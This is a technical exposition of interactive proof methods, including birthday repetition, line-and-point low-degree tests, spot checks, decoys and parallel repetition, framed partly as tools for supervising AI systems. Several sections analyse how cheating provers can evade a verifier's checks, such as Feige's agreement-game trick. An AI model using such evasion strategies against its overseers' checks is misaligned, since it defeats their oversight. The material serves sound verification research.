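Since each clause has three variables, a batch of k clauses and a batch of l variables from a formula with N variables have 3kl/N meeting points on average. With 100 clauses and 100 variables from a formula with 10,000 variables, the average is three, and there is at least one about 95 percent of the time. For a claim of size n (variables plus clauses), batches of roughly √n items are enough. The exchange then takes about √n bits, up to logarithmic factors, whereas writing out an assignment could take n bits.

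A prover that sees its whole batch could adapt each answer to the other questions in it, so Aaronson and colleagues had to show that this does not help. They convert any cheating strategy for batches into one for the ordinary clause/variable game. Given a single clause, the first prover picks k − 1 others at random and lists them all in a standard order. It then answers as it would in the batch game and returns only the values for the real clause. The second prover does the same with its variable. Whenever the two sets of answers would have passed the batch test, the returned values pass the ordinary one. The standard order matters because a real clause that always came first would be easy to spot.

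The invented batches differ from real ones in that they always meet somewhere, because the real clause contains the real variable. More precisely, the number of meeting points skews the odds: a pair of batches with six of them turns up twice as often as a pair with three. If the expected number is 3, the actual number varies a lot and the skew is large. If it is in the hundreds, the actual number stays close to the average and the skew nearly disappears. The result is

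value with batches ≤ value of the clause/variable game + O(√(N/(kl)))

For 10,000 variables, the skew could change the provers' chance of winning by up to about 0.22 with batches of 100, and by about 0.02 with batches of 1,000. Dinur's theorem guarantees only that cheating provers lose the ordinary game with some fixed probability below 1/24. The argument therefore proves nothing about batches of 100, even though two such batches usually meet. The argument works only for batches of c√N items, where c is a fairly large constant. For batches well below √N, Aaronson and colleagues show by a different argument that the chance of rejection is at least proportional to kl/N.

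Birthday repetition checks far more than asking independent questions one at a time, but much less than asking related questions. Suppose again that the provers' best assignment violates 10 percent of the clauses. In 100 rounds of the ordinary game, the verifier sends 100 clauses and 100 variables and catches the provers with probability at least 96 percent. If it sends 100 clauses and 100 variables as two independent batches, the first prover finds about ten clauses that the agreed assignment violates and changes one variable in each. Each changed variable has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the second prover's batch, so the verifier notices a change only about 10 percent of the time.

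In return, the verifier gets some protection against hints. In the ordinary game, a hint that rules out one variable lets the first prover win every time. In a batch with ten violated clauses, the same hint makes only one of the ten changes safe and lowers the prover's risk from 9.6 to 8.7 percent.

Larger batches do not automatically push the soundness error towards zero. Aaronson and colleagues give a counterexample in which the verifier rejects whenever the first prover's question is number 1, whatever the answers, so enlarging the second prover's batch has no effect. Their theorem shows only that batches of the right size preserve most of the original game's power to catch cheats. To get a soundness error of δ, they start from a different rewriting of the formula that already has a small error, and their protocol then exchanges n^(1/2 + o(1)) bits times a polynomial in 1/δ. *A Birthday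 Repetition Theorem and Complexity of Approximating Dense CSPs* (2016) later showed that, under mild conditions on the game, the value falls exponentially in kl/n, where n is the total number of questions.

### Without the Exponential Time Hypothesis

About √n bits are enough for a 3SAT protocol with independent questions. The argument that no protocol could use far fewer relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture now known to be false. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It held that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

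If the verifier and provers exchange p bits in total, their protocol is a free game of size about 2^p. The approximation algorithm for free games estimates the game's value in about 2^O(p²) steps, and that estimate shows whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. A protocol with far fewer than √n bits would therefore give a faster 3SAT algorithm than ETH allows.

In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute ETH. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The saving grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the exponent is only about 7.5 times smaller than n for a formula with 2^10,000 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that such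 a bound does not show whether the algorithm beats the best older ones at any size anyone could write down.

The refutation does not weaken the protocol, because the soundness of birthday repetition rests on Dinur's theorem and a counting argument, and it holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues mention the refutation because they doubt that proofs used to check AI models should depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions when AI is already overturning such assumptions.

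Fortnow also points out that a consequence of ETH can still be true if ETH is false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) derive many such consequences from the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. SH implies that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

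Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for transferring lower bounds from ETH to SH with a small loss in the exponent. The rule applies to birthday repetition because it turns a 3SAT formula of size n into a free game of size N, where log N is about √n. The last two rows of the table give the resulting bounds, for protocols in which the verifier's final check uses no extra coin tosses.

| Result | Relied on ETH? | Status now |
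|---|---|---|
| Independent questions can check a 3SAT claim with about √n bits | no | proved |
| AM(2) = AM | no | proved |
| An algorithm approximates the value of a free game in time N^O(log N) | no | proved |
| A p-bit protocol for 3SAT gives an algorithm taking about 2^O(p²) steps | no | proved |
| No protocol with independent questions can use far fewer than √n bits | yes | if SH holds, n^(1/2−ε) bits are too few |
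| No algorithm for free games is much faster than N^(log N) | yes | if SH holds, time N^((log N)^(1−ε)) is too short |

Even if SH also fails, a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating free games would be a major result, because combining it with birthday repetition would solve 3SAT in about 2^√n steps. That is far fewer than the algorithms known as of October 2026 need.

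## Encoding a claim so that each question looks random

When a verifier asks two provers about entries of a plain table, each prover can work out the other's question if the two are related, but independent questions rarely check anything. The proof that MIP = NEXP eases this conflict by having the provers extend the table to a much larger one, built so that changing one original entry changes almost every entry of the extension. The verifier can then ask about random places in the larger table, using two questions that are related but still hide what a prover would need to know to cheat.

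### Extending a table over a finite field

A finite field is a finite set of numbers that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The simplest kind uses the whole numbers below some prime and keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 1,009, for example, 1,000 + 10 = 1.

Take a table with four entries: A(0,0) = 1, A(0,1) = 0, A(1,0) = 0 and A(1,1) = 1. The polynomial

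P(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy = 1 − x − y + 2xy

has the same values at those four places, but it also has a value everywhere else, such as P(5, 8) = 68. The table now has 1,009², or about a million, entries. P is multilinear, which means that no variable in it is squared or raised to a higher power. Babai and colleagues prove that every such table has exactly one multilinear extension, so honest provers have no choice about how to fill in the new entries.

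A table with 1,024 entries needs ten variables, because it takes ten bits to number the entries. Its extension has about 10^30 entries and a degree of at most 10, since no term multiplies more than ten variables. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/q of the points, where q is the number of elements in the field. Here d/q is 10/1,009, or just under 1 percent. If two such tables differ in a single entry, comparing them at a random entry finds the difference one time in 1,024, while comparing their extensions at a random point finds it more than 99 percent of the time.

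### A line and a point

A line in this larger table consists of the points a + t·b, where a is a starting point, b is a direction and t runs through all 1,009 field elements. The line-and-point test has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random line to one prover (the line prover), which returns a polynomial in t, of degree at most 10, for the values along that line.
2. The verifier sends a random point on the line to the other prover (the point prover), which returns the value at that point.
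3. The verifier accepts if the polynomial has that value at that point.

Two provers that answer from the same extended table always pass. The line and the point are each uniformly random on their own, but they are closely related. Specifying a point takes about 99.8 bits, and the line determines 89.8 of them, leaving 10. The line prover therefore has a 1/1,009 chance of guessing the point, compared with a 1/3 chance of guessing the other question for a prover that receives a clause. The point prover is even less likely to guess the line, because about 10^27 lines pass through its point.

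The verifier is also much more likely to catch a lie. In the clause/variable game, a prover could change only one of the three variables. Here, if the point prover answers from a polynomial g of degree 10 and the line prover returns anything other than g's values along the line, the two polynomials agree on at most 10 of the line's 1,009 points. The verifier therefore rejects more than 99 percent of the time.

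Small hints therefore help the line prover little. Ruling out a single point, the kind of hint that broke the clause test, only raises its chance of passing with a false polynomial from 10/1,009 to 10/1,008. If it learns one bit, such as which half of the line contains the point, it can choose a false polynomial that matches g at ten points in that half and pass about 2 percent of the time. Three bits raise this to about 8 percent. Seven bits can narrow the point down to eight candidates, and the protection then fails because a false polynomial can match g at all eight.

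The verifier must not always describe the line by starting from the point prover's point, because the line prover would then know its partner's question. In *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026), the verifier sends a and b to the line prover and a + λb to the point prover, for a random nonzero λ. The line prover is then left with 1,008 candidates for its partner's point. Ji and colleagues give each line a standard starting point that does not depend on which point on the line the verifier drew.

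### Answers that come from no polynomial

The 99 percent figure assumes that the point prover answers from a polynomial of degree 10, but a cheating prover can use any table. For example, it might answer from one polynomial when the first coordinate is below 505 and from another otherwise. Along almost every line, the first coordinate takes each of the 1,009 values once, so the line crosses both regions. The line prover can match the table on all the points in one region, at most 505, and on perhaps ten points in the other. The verifier therefore rejects about 49 percent of the time.

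The low-degree testing theorem covers every other way the answers can differ from a polynomial. The version that Amireddy and colleagues use requires a field with more than C·d³ elements, for some constant C. If the verifier rejects with probability δ, and δ is small enough, the point prover's answers agree with a single polynomial of degree d on all but a fraction 4δ of the points. For example, if the provers fail 0.1 percent of the time, and that is small enough for the theorem to apply, the point prover's answers match one polynomial on at least 99.6 percent of the points.

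The theorem leaves C unspecified. For degree 10, it requires a field with more than 1,000·C elements, so it may not cover a field with 1,009. Sharper analyses need a field whose size is only proportional to the degree. *An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test* (2023) gives one that also covers provers that fail the test most of the time. It shows that their answers must still match some polynomial on a significant share of the points.

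Another reason for the verifier to ask about uniformly random points is that the theorem allows a small share of wrong answers. A uniformly random point has a wrong answer with probability at most 4δ, but if the provers could predict which points the verifier preferred, they could put all their wrong answers there.

Babai and colleagues used an earlier test, the multilinearity test, which checks only lines along which a single coordinate changes. A multilinear polynomial is linear along each of these lines. *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (Ito and Vidick, 2012) describes a short version with three provers. Half the time, the verifier sends all three the same point, and their answers must match. Otherwise it sends three points that differ only in one coordinate, and their answers must fit a straight line. Each prover sees one uniformly random point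 in both cases, so it cannot tell which check is being run. In the four-corner colouring test, knowing this was enough for the provers to win every round.

Restricting the test to such lines weakens it. In the example with two regions, the first coordinate stays fixed along nine of the ten directions, so the provers pass on all those lines and the rejection rate falls from 49 to about 5 percent. *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme case. If the point prover answers with the square of the first coordinate, the provers fail only on lines in the first direction. With ten variables they pass at least 90 percent of the time, although no multilinear polynomial matches more than 0.2 percent of the answers. The verifier therefore has to check enough lines in every direction.

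Using lines in all directions takes more random bits, about 180 per line in the ten-variable example. In *On derandomizing the line-point low-degree test*, Harsha, Kopparty and colleagues (2026) asked how far a verifier can cut down the set of lines when there are two variables. They built a table that matches a suitable polynomial on half the points of an average permitted line, yet agrees with any single polynomial of similar degree at very few points overall. In a field of about a million elements, their set of lines has about 1,000 directions, so the point prover could guess its partner's line only one time in 1,000. The test fails because of the structure of the permitted directions, even though neither prover can guess the other's question well. Their example uses fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, and it is not known whether a similar example exists in fields such as the integers modulo 1,009.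 They also prove that a modest number of directions is enough once the field is large compared with the square of the degree.

### Getting back to the claim

Passing these tests shows that the provers are answering from a polynomial. The verifier must still check whether the table encoded by that polynomial satisfies an exponentially long list of constraints. Babai and colleagues combine the constraints into one sum. Each violated constraint adds a positive amount, so the sum is zero only if the table satisfies them all. They check the sum with a method that Nisan and three colleagues had circulated a month earlier.

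The entries in the four-entry table, for example, add up to 2. Suppose one prover claims they add up to 3, while the other answers from P.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial S(x) = P(x, 0) + P(x, 1). The true S equals 1 everywhere, so S(0) + S(1) = 2. To support its claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 1 + x.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 400. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at x = 0, so the prover is now committed to another false claim, that P(400, 0) + P(400, 1) is 401 when it is really 1.
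3. The verifier asks for P(400, y) as a polynomial in y, and the prover has to falsify this too. The verifier picks a random y, say 77, keeps it from this prover and asks the other one for P(400, 77).

The false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/1,009. The last step is a line-and-point question, since the first prover knows that x is 400 but not that y is 77. For a table with 2^100 entries, the number of steps grows with the number of variables, which is 100, rather than with the number of entries. In the full protocol, each constraint involves three entries, and the verifier needs the table's value at only three random points.

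Sometimes a verifier wants one particular entry, such as A(0,1), without revealing which. It can draw a random line through (0,1), say with direction (5,7), and ask for the values at t = 1, 2 and 3. The points are (5,8), (10,15) and (15,22), and the values are 68, 276 and 624. Along the line, P is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, so three values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is

3 × 68 − 3 × 276 + 624 = 0

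which is A(0,1). Each of the three points is uniformly random when taken alone, so a prover that sees only one of them learns nothing about the entry the verifier wants. Theorists call this random self-reduction, because it turns a question about any chosen input into questions about random inputs to the same function. The table with 1,024 entries needs 11 points.

In 1990 Beaver and Feigenbaum applied the idea to instance hiding, in which someone uses powerful machines to compute a function without showing them the input. Each machine receives one point on the line. The machines must not share their points, because two of them could compute 2 × (5,8) − (10,15) = (0,1) and recover the input. Basic instance hiding also relies on the machines to answer correctly, whereas a cross-checking verifier has to test that the provers are using a polynomial.

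### ResCertify

In November 2026 Czerner and colleagues released ResCertify, a program that uses these methods to carry out their protocol for showing that a logical formula has no solution. The usual evidence is a resolution refutation, a list of clauses in which each new clause follows from two earlier ones. For example, "y or z" follows from "x or y" and "not-x or z". The list ends with the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

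The provers encode the list as three multilinear polynomials, one for the clauses and two that record which earlier clauses each new one came from. The verifier checks most of the argument with one prover, in steps like those above, and asks the other for just three values. The field has 2^61 − 1 elements, so a false claim has very little chance of passing these steps. Czerner and colleagues' bound puts this chance below three in a billion for a check with a million arithmetic operations, a thousand variables and degree 6.

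Czerner and colleagues ran the program on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, and all but 16 finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a program that reads the whole refutation, and it received about 1,000 times less data. The provers' 150-fold overhead is relative to picosat, the solver that found the refutations. They extrapolate that their verifier could take one second to check a refutation that would take tracecheck 40 hours, though they call this speculative. Tracecheck and picosat are both older than today's best programs.

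The program omits the multilinearity test, which the written protocol includes, and relies on the three values coming from multilinear polynomials. Since the verifier still has to trust that the provers are independent, Czerner and colleagues recommend such protocols for safety but not for security. A verifier might use one to catch a faulty solver, but not to defend against an attacker who controls both provers. If the provers share their questions, the line prover knows the point and can choose a false polynomial that has the right value there.

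### Provers that draw their own questions

In every protocol discussed so far, the verifier draws the questions and keeps its random bits private. In the proof of MIP* = RE, which concerns provers that share quantum entanglement, the provers draw the questions instead. Ji and colleagues need to shrink the verifier's work repeatedly, so the verifier cannot write out long questions itself.

The verifier could not trust ordinary provers with this, because a prover that holds the random string behind both questions can work out its partner's. It could promise not to look, but no test would show whether it had kept the promise. Entangled provers can make measurements that destroy the information they are not supposed to have, and the verifier can test whether they do. For a line and a point, the method works like this:

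1. The provers share many pairs of entangled particles. If both measure their particles in the standard way, they get the same random bits, which encode a point x and a direction v.
2. The point prover measures the particles for x in the standard way and those for v in an incompatible way. By the uncertainty principle, this erases what it could have learned about v.
3. The line prover measures v in the standard way. It then extracts only enough about x to identify the line, and erases the position of x along it.

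The point prover ends up with a random point and the line prover with a random line through it. To the line prover, every point on the line is equally likely to be the other prover's. The verifier enforces this by asking the provers, in short test questions, to measure in one way or the other. Provers can score almost perfectly only if they hold the right particles and measure them as instructed. If the original questions have length polynomial in 2^n, the test questions have length polynomial in n. In *MIPco = coRE*, Lin (2025) simplified the method and showed that it also works under a more general mathematical model of entanglement.

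The first proof of MIP* = RE relied on an analysis of the low-degree test that contained an error. In their 2020 paper on the low individual degree test, Ji and colleagues repaired the proof by switching to lines along which one coordinate changes. They have since used language models to produce a computer-checked proof of the main theorem. Provers on ordinary computers cannot use the method, because they can keep a copy of their random bits.

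### When the check needs a black box

For the encoding to work, the verifier's checking rule must be a formula. "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so the verifier can evaluate the rule at values like x = 400 and y = 77, which aren't truth values. The provers' table can contain anything, because every table has a multilinear extension.

Suppose the rule instead uses a black box, which returns yes or no for each input but whose workings nobody can write down as a formula. The box accepts only strings of zeros and ones, so it has no answer for x = 400. Its answers have a multilinear extension, but computing that extension at a random point generally requires the box's answer to every possible input, which means 2^100 answers for 100-bit inputs.

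A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. MIP = NEXP does not relativize. Babai and colleagues note that Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already found a black box for which separated provers cannot always establish even that a formula has no solution.

This matters for proposals to supervise AI systems with interactive proofs, because their checking rules often include human judgement. People can answer questions, but nobody can write their judgement as a formula and evaluate it at 400. A guarantee that requires evaluating such a formula does not apply when the rule includes human judgement, so a protocol for supervising AI this way should relativize.

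The requirement is a rule of thumb. It does not apply when a program can do all the checking, as in ResCertify, and meeting it does not make a protocol safe. A black box that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition, but not the limits of the machines' intuition. Some protocols that relativize use provers with opposing interests. With any black box, two competing provers can establish everything in PSPACE, and everything in NEXP if each can also question the other as though it were a fixed table. Other protocols, described in the next sections, allow a black box if the result is not too sensitive to its answers.

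A verifier cannot hide a question about an ordinary fact, such as whether a bridge was open on Tuesday, by asking about a random point on a line through it. The question has to make sense to the prover, so its wording reveals the subject. Any other question the verifier could use to cross-check the answer is likely to mention the same bridge or the same day.

A verifier could try to apply the encoding to such questions by listing 1,024 yes-or-no questions in advance and asking only for values of the multilinear extension of the answers. Each request would look random, and 11 of them would recover any single answer. But an honest prover would have to answer all 1,024 questions before it could reply to one request. Honest provers with a mathematical proof can share one exact table, but two honest witnesses rarely agree on everything. If they disagreed on even one answer, their replies would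 differ at 99 percent of the points, and the verifier would reject them almost as reliably as it rejects liars.

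## Decoys, repeat questions and repeated tests

A verifier that cannot turn its questions into random points can still ask them in their ordinary form and hide which answers it will compare. It can hide one comparison among many questions, give different provers different roles, or ask many questions at once. These methods don't need algebra, so they also work when the answers depend on human judgement or on a black box. However, the verifier catches fewer lies per question than with the line-and-point test.

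### One answer out of twenty

In the basic method, the spot check of Babai and colleagues, the verifier randomly picks one of the questions it asks the first prover and repeats it to the second. Guan and colleagues work out how much weaker this is than questioning a single prover whose answers are all fixed in advance. Let q be the number of questions and e the highest probability with which any fixed table of answers gets a false claim accepted.

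1. Let b be the probability that the first prover departs from the second prover's fixed table on at least one question.
2. When the first prover keeps to the table, the verifier sees exactly what the table would have shown it. The provers therefore get through this way with probability at most e. The probability is also at most 1 − b, because the first prover keeps to the table only that often.
3. When the first prover departs from the table, the second prover's question exposes it with probability at least 1/q. The provers get through this way with probability at most b × (1 − 1/q).
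4. The total of the two is largest when b = 1 − e, which gives

soundness error ≤ 1 − (1 − e)/q

With 20 questions and e = 1/3, the bound is 1 − 1/30, or about 0.967. The verifier needs 136 independent runs to bring it below 1 percent. Doubling the number of questions per run roughly doubles the number of runs needed, so the total number of questions roughly quadruples.

No better bound holds in general, because the clause/variable game attains this one. In that game, the first prover answers three questions, one for each variable in its clause, and the best fixed assignment satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. With q = 3 and e = 7/8, the formula gives 23/24, the exact value of the game.

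In Guan and colleagues' version, the verifier picks the second prover's question only after the first prover has finished answering, so nobody can leak it to the first prover beforehand. The verifier still has to hide the first prover's answers from the second prover, which could otherwise copy any departure from the table.

Fortnow and colleagues get a much lower error by using more provers. Their verifier puts each question to a new group of provers, picked at random from a large pool, and rejects unless the whole group agrees. The fixed table now holds the pool's majority answer to each question. The groups use up at most a quarter of the pool, so at most two thirds of the remaining provers can disagree with the majority on a yes-or-no question. A group of m provers therefore contradicts the table unanimously with probability at most (2/3)^m. With 20 questions and groups of 20, the soundness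 error is about 0.34 instead of 0.967, and five runs are enough instead of 136. The verifier asks fewer questions in total (2,000 rather than 2,856), but it needs a pool of 1,600 provers that cannot communicate.

Both versions rely on honest provers giving identical answers. If two honest provers disagreed on 2 percent of the questions, they would pass a single two-prover run 98 percent of the time but all 136 runs only about 6 percent of the time. The verifier would then have to count mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. Cheating provers may fail as few as 3.3 percent of the runs, and distinguishing that from 2 percent takes about 3,000 runs if the chances of rejecting honest provers and accepting cheating ones are each to be at most 1 percent.

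### Repeat questions and decoys

The spot check always repeats a question. Other tests mix repeat questions with pairs of different questions, and in the four-corner colouring test the provers could win every round once they had a single bit telling them which kind had come up. With a third prover, the verifier can put a repeat into every round. It picks one prover at random as the odd one out and sends it one corner, then sends both of the others a different corner. Those two must give the same colour, and the odd one out must give a different colour.

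Provers who share the colouring 1, 2, 3, 3 fail one round in six, and no strategy does better. Any shared colouring gives two corners the same colour, so it fails at least that often. If the colourings differ at some corner, at least two of the three possible pairs of provers disagree there, so the provers fail at least 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 of rounds. The verifier catches the provers twice as often as in the two-prover test, but asks three questions a round instead of two.

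A bit indicating whether the round contains a repeat no longer helps the provers, since every round contains one. The verifier must instead hide from each prover whether it is the odd one out. If the provers knew, the odd one out could answer "colour 1" and the others "colour 2", and they would pass every time.

A decoy question is meant to hide roles too, but the verifier accepts any answer to it. In a test that asks each prover one question at a time, this achieves nothing. Suppose that a share g of the rounds is real and the verifier accepts everything in the rest. The provers lose nothing by treating every round as real, so their best strategy is the one they would have used anyway, and

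value with decoys = 1 − g × (1 − value)

The formula from earlier has 10,000 variables, and every assignment violates at least 10 percent of its clauses. If the verifier draws the clause and the variable independently in 99 percent of the rounds and ignores the answers in those rounds, the first prover's chance of naming its partner's variable drops from one in three to about one in 290. But the guaranteed chance of rejection per round also drops, from 1/30 to 1/3,000, so the verifier needs about 13,800 rounds instead of 136. A repeat question is more useful than a decoy because the verifier can catch a wrong answer to it.

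Decoys can change the provers' behaviour only if a prover sees several of its questions before it has to answer any of them.

### Asking everything at once

When a verifier runs its rounds one after another, the provers' chances of passing each round multiply. Kempe and Vidick (2010) point out in *Parallel Repetition of Entangled Games* that these chances also multiply if the verifier plays each copy of the test with a different pair of provers.

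Parallel repetition uses only two provers and one round. The verifier draws n question pairs independently, sends each prover all n of its questions together, and accepts only if the provers win every copy. The verifier has to keep the provers apart only once. Some applications also require a single round, as proofs that certain problems are hard to approximate often do.

The provers' chances of winning do not always multiply when they play several copies of a test at once. Researchers at first assumed that they did, and Fortnow and colleagues relied on this in an early version of their paper. They later withdrew two results that depended on it, after Fortnow found a counterexample. In it, each prover gets a random bit and may turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, and the provers win if they end up with different bits. They can win one copy half the time. With two copies, each prover can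 keep its bits if both are 0 and otherwise turn everything into 1s. The provers then win both copies whenever exactly one of them received two 0s, which happens with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, rather than the 1/4 that multiplying would give.

Uriel Feige found a more extreme example in 1991. In his agreement game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit. Each prover answers by naming one of the two provers and a bit, as in "the first prover has 0", and the verifier accepts if the two answers are identical and true. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that the value is 1/2:

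1. Suppose that the provers win when the first prover has 0, whichever bit the second has. The first prover gives the same answer in both cases, so that answer must be about its own bit.
2. The second prover must therefore say "the first prover has 0" whatever it receives, and the provers lose whenever the first prover has 1. The same argument works with 0 and 1 swapped.
3. So the provers either win both cases for one value of the first bit and neither for the other, or win at most one case for each value. Either way, they win at most two of the four equally likely cases.

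Now the verifier plays two copies at once, so each prover receives two bits. In copy 1 both provers make a claim about the first prover's bit, and in copy 2 both make a claim about the second prover's bit. Each prover reports its own bit truthfully and guesses that its partner's bit equals the one it received in the other copy, so only two of the four bits matter.

| First prover's bit in copy 1 | Second prover's bit in copy 2 | Claims in copy 1 | Claims in copy 2 | Verifier |
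|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "first has 0", "first has 0" | "second has 0", "second has 0" | accepts |
| 0 | 1 | "first has 0", "first has 1" | "second has 0", "second has 1" | rejects |
| 1 | 0 | "first has 1", "first has 0" | "second has 1", "second has 0" | rejects |
| 1 | 1 | "first has 1", "first has 1" | "second has 1", "second has 1" | accepts |

The provers win both copies half the time, exactly as often as they can win one. The second copy adds nothing to the test.

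Neither prover has learned anything about its partner's questions, since all four bits are independent. Each guess is right half the time, but the two guesses are always both right or both wrong. According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the mistaken proof that chances multiply assumes that a prover's answer in one copy depends only on its question in that copy. Hiding the partner's questions perfectly does not make this true, because each prover still sees its own questions in both copies.

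More copies do eventually help. *Guess Your Neighbor's Input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the provers' best chance of winning every copy as 5/16 for three copies and 2^(−n/2) for any even number n. Fourteen copies therefore bring that chance below 1 percent, but seven separate rounds would be enough to do the same. Provers using the best strategy for three copies win the first two less often than with the trick above, but whenever they win those two, they also win the third.

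### Raz's parallel repetition theorem

Oleg Verbitsky showed in 1994 that the value always tends to zero as the number of copies grows, provided that it starts below 1. Ran Raz proved in 1998 that it falls exponentially. MIT OpenCourseWare states the theorem in the form that follows from Holenstein's simpler proof. If the value of a game is at most 1 − ε, then

value of n copies ≤ (1 − ε)^(γε²n/c)

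where c is a bound on the length of the answers and γ is a constant that is the same for all games. For separate rounds the exponent would simply be n. Tricks like the one in the agreement game can therefore slow the decline, but they cannot stop it, and the number of possible questions does not affect the bound.

For some games the slowdown is severe. In the colouring game on a ring of 101 corners, the best cheating provers lose one round in 202, and 928 separate rounds bring their chance of winning every round below 1 percent. The number of separate rounds needed grows in proportion to the size of the ring, while the number of parallel copies needed grows at least as fast as the square of that size.

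The proof turns a strategy that is too good at many copies into one that is too good at a single copy, which is impossible. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen (2015), in *Anchoring games for parallel repetition*, outline the steps:

1. If the provers win all n copies too often, there must be some group of copies and one further copy such that, after winning the group, they win the further copy with a probability above the value of the game.
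2. Two provers who face only one real copy could exploit this. Each puts its real question in the place of the further copy, invents questions for all the other places, and returns only the answer to the real one.
3. The invented questions have to look like real ones from a run in which the provers had won the group. Winning links the two provers' questions in complicated ways, so the provers must coordinate their inventions, although neither knows the other's real question.
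4. They do this with shared random bits that settle at least one of the two questions in every other place. Given these bits, each prover can fill in the rest of its own list alone.

The last step is difficult because the right way to draw the shared bits depends on both real questions. With two provers, the right way is nearly the same whichever of the two questions one knows, and that is close enough. This argument fails with three or more provers, and *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) still describes the general case as open.

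### Confuse questions and blanks

Before Raz's proof, Feige and Joe Kilian had found a way around the problem by adding decoys. In a version described by Kempe and Vidick, the verifier sends each prover a list of ℓ questions. At √ℓ randomly chosen positions, the two provers' questions form a real pair from the game. At the other positions, the verifier draws "confuse" questions independently for each prover and ignores the answers. A list of 10,000 questions therefore has 100 real ones and 9,900 decoys. At every position, each prover's question follows the same probabilities as in the original game, so neither prover can tell from its own list which positions are real.

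A prover that bases one answer on its other questions is now relying mostly on random material unrelated to its partner's list. Feige and Kilian proved that either its answer to a given question varies so much with the rest of the list that its partner cannot match it, or it answers almost every question independently of the others, as it would in separate rounds. Their proof covers games in which the first prover's answer leaves only one acceptable answer for the second, such as the clause/variable game. In their result, the soundness error falls only polynomially with the length of the list, not exponentially.

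For other games, the verifier also mixes in repeat questions. A list of 10,000 then contains 100 real pairs, 100 repeats and 9,800 confuse questions. Kempe and Vidick point out that honest provers can fail the repeats, because a game may have a perfect strategy in which the two provers answer the same question differently.

In the agreement game without decoys, cheating provers can group ten copies into five pairs and use Feige's trick on each pair, which gives them a 1 in 32 chance of winning. If the verifier hides the ten real copies at random among 90 decoys, the provers can still pair neighbouring places, but a pair rarely contains two of them, so one lucky match seldom wins two real copies. The trick then has only about a 1 in 670 chance of success, not far from the 1 in 1,024 for ten separate rounds.

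But the verifier has to ask each prover for 100 answers to achieve this. If it had checked all 100 copies, the provers' chance of passing would have been 2^−50, or less than one in a quadrillion. The decoys make the provers behave more as they would in separate rounds, but they also make the verifier much less likely to catch cheating than if it checked every copy. They are useful mainly when checking answers takes much more effort than asking questions, for example if a person has to compare the answers.

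Bavarian and colleagues use a simpler kind of decoy. The verifier draws a question pair as usual, then replaces each question with a blank, independently and with probability α. If either prover gets a blank, the verifier accepts. A prover with a blank therefore knows that the verifier will accept, but a prover with an ordinary question cannot tell whether its partner also has one. With α of about 0.134, neither question is replaced with probability 3/4, and the game's value becomes 1/4 + 3/4 × the old value.

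In the eight-clause test, such blanks lower the first prover's chance of guessing its partner's question only from 0.33 to 0.29. Feige's trick also still works, since with blanks one copy of the agreement game has value 5/8 and two copies have value 17/32, well above the 25/64 that separate rounds would give.

Blanks simplify the proof. A blank can appear opposite any question, so one can replace first one prover's real question with a blank and then the other's, and each replacement barely changes how to draw the shared bits in step 4. After both replacements, the draw depends on neither question, so the provers can make it before the game starts. The argument works for any number of provers, so a verifier that adds blanks gets an exponential decline even where no general theorem exists. In the variant Lin uses, α is 1/2 and the provers must answer blanks with a set symbol, so two provers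 with the same question always have to give the same answer, even if both have blanks.

The table shows how these decoys affect the eight-clause test when the verifier runs it in separate rounds. It also includes another Feige and Kilian game, mentioned by Bavarian and colleagues, that turns a value v into (2 + v)/3.

| Decoys | Share of real pairs | Rejection per round | Rounds for 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
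| none | 1 | 1/24 | 109 |
| blanks, α ≈ 0.134 | 3/4 | 1/32 | 146 |
| Feige and Kilian's (2 + v)/3 game | 1/3 (in effect) | 1/72 | 330 |
| blanks, α = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/96 | 440 |
| confuse questions, as in a list of 10,000 | 1/100 | 1/2,400 | about 11,000 |

Parallel copies have much weaker guarantees. Bavarian and colleagues give an explicit bound on the provers' chance of winning repeated games with blanks. For the eight-clause test, with α of about 0.134, that bound falls below 1 percent only after trillions of copies. The provers' real chance may fall far sooner, but nobody has proved that it does. A verifier that can keep its provers apart for 109 short rounds, or let them talk only between rounds, does better to ask its questions in sequence, without decoys.

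## Hiding questions when there is only one machine

The protocols described so far need at least two provers and a way to keep them apart. A verifier that has only one machine can imitate this separation by encrypting its questions, so that the machine answers without being able to read them. If the verifier controls the hardware, it can instead erase the machine's memory of one question before asking the next.

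### Computing on a question without reading it

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data. The verifier encrypts its question, and the machine runs its usual answering procedure on the encrypted version (the ciphertext). The result is an encrypted answer that only the verifier can decrypt.

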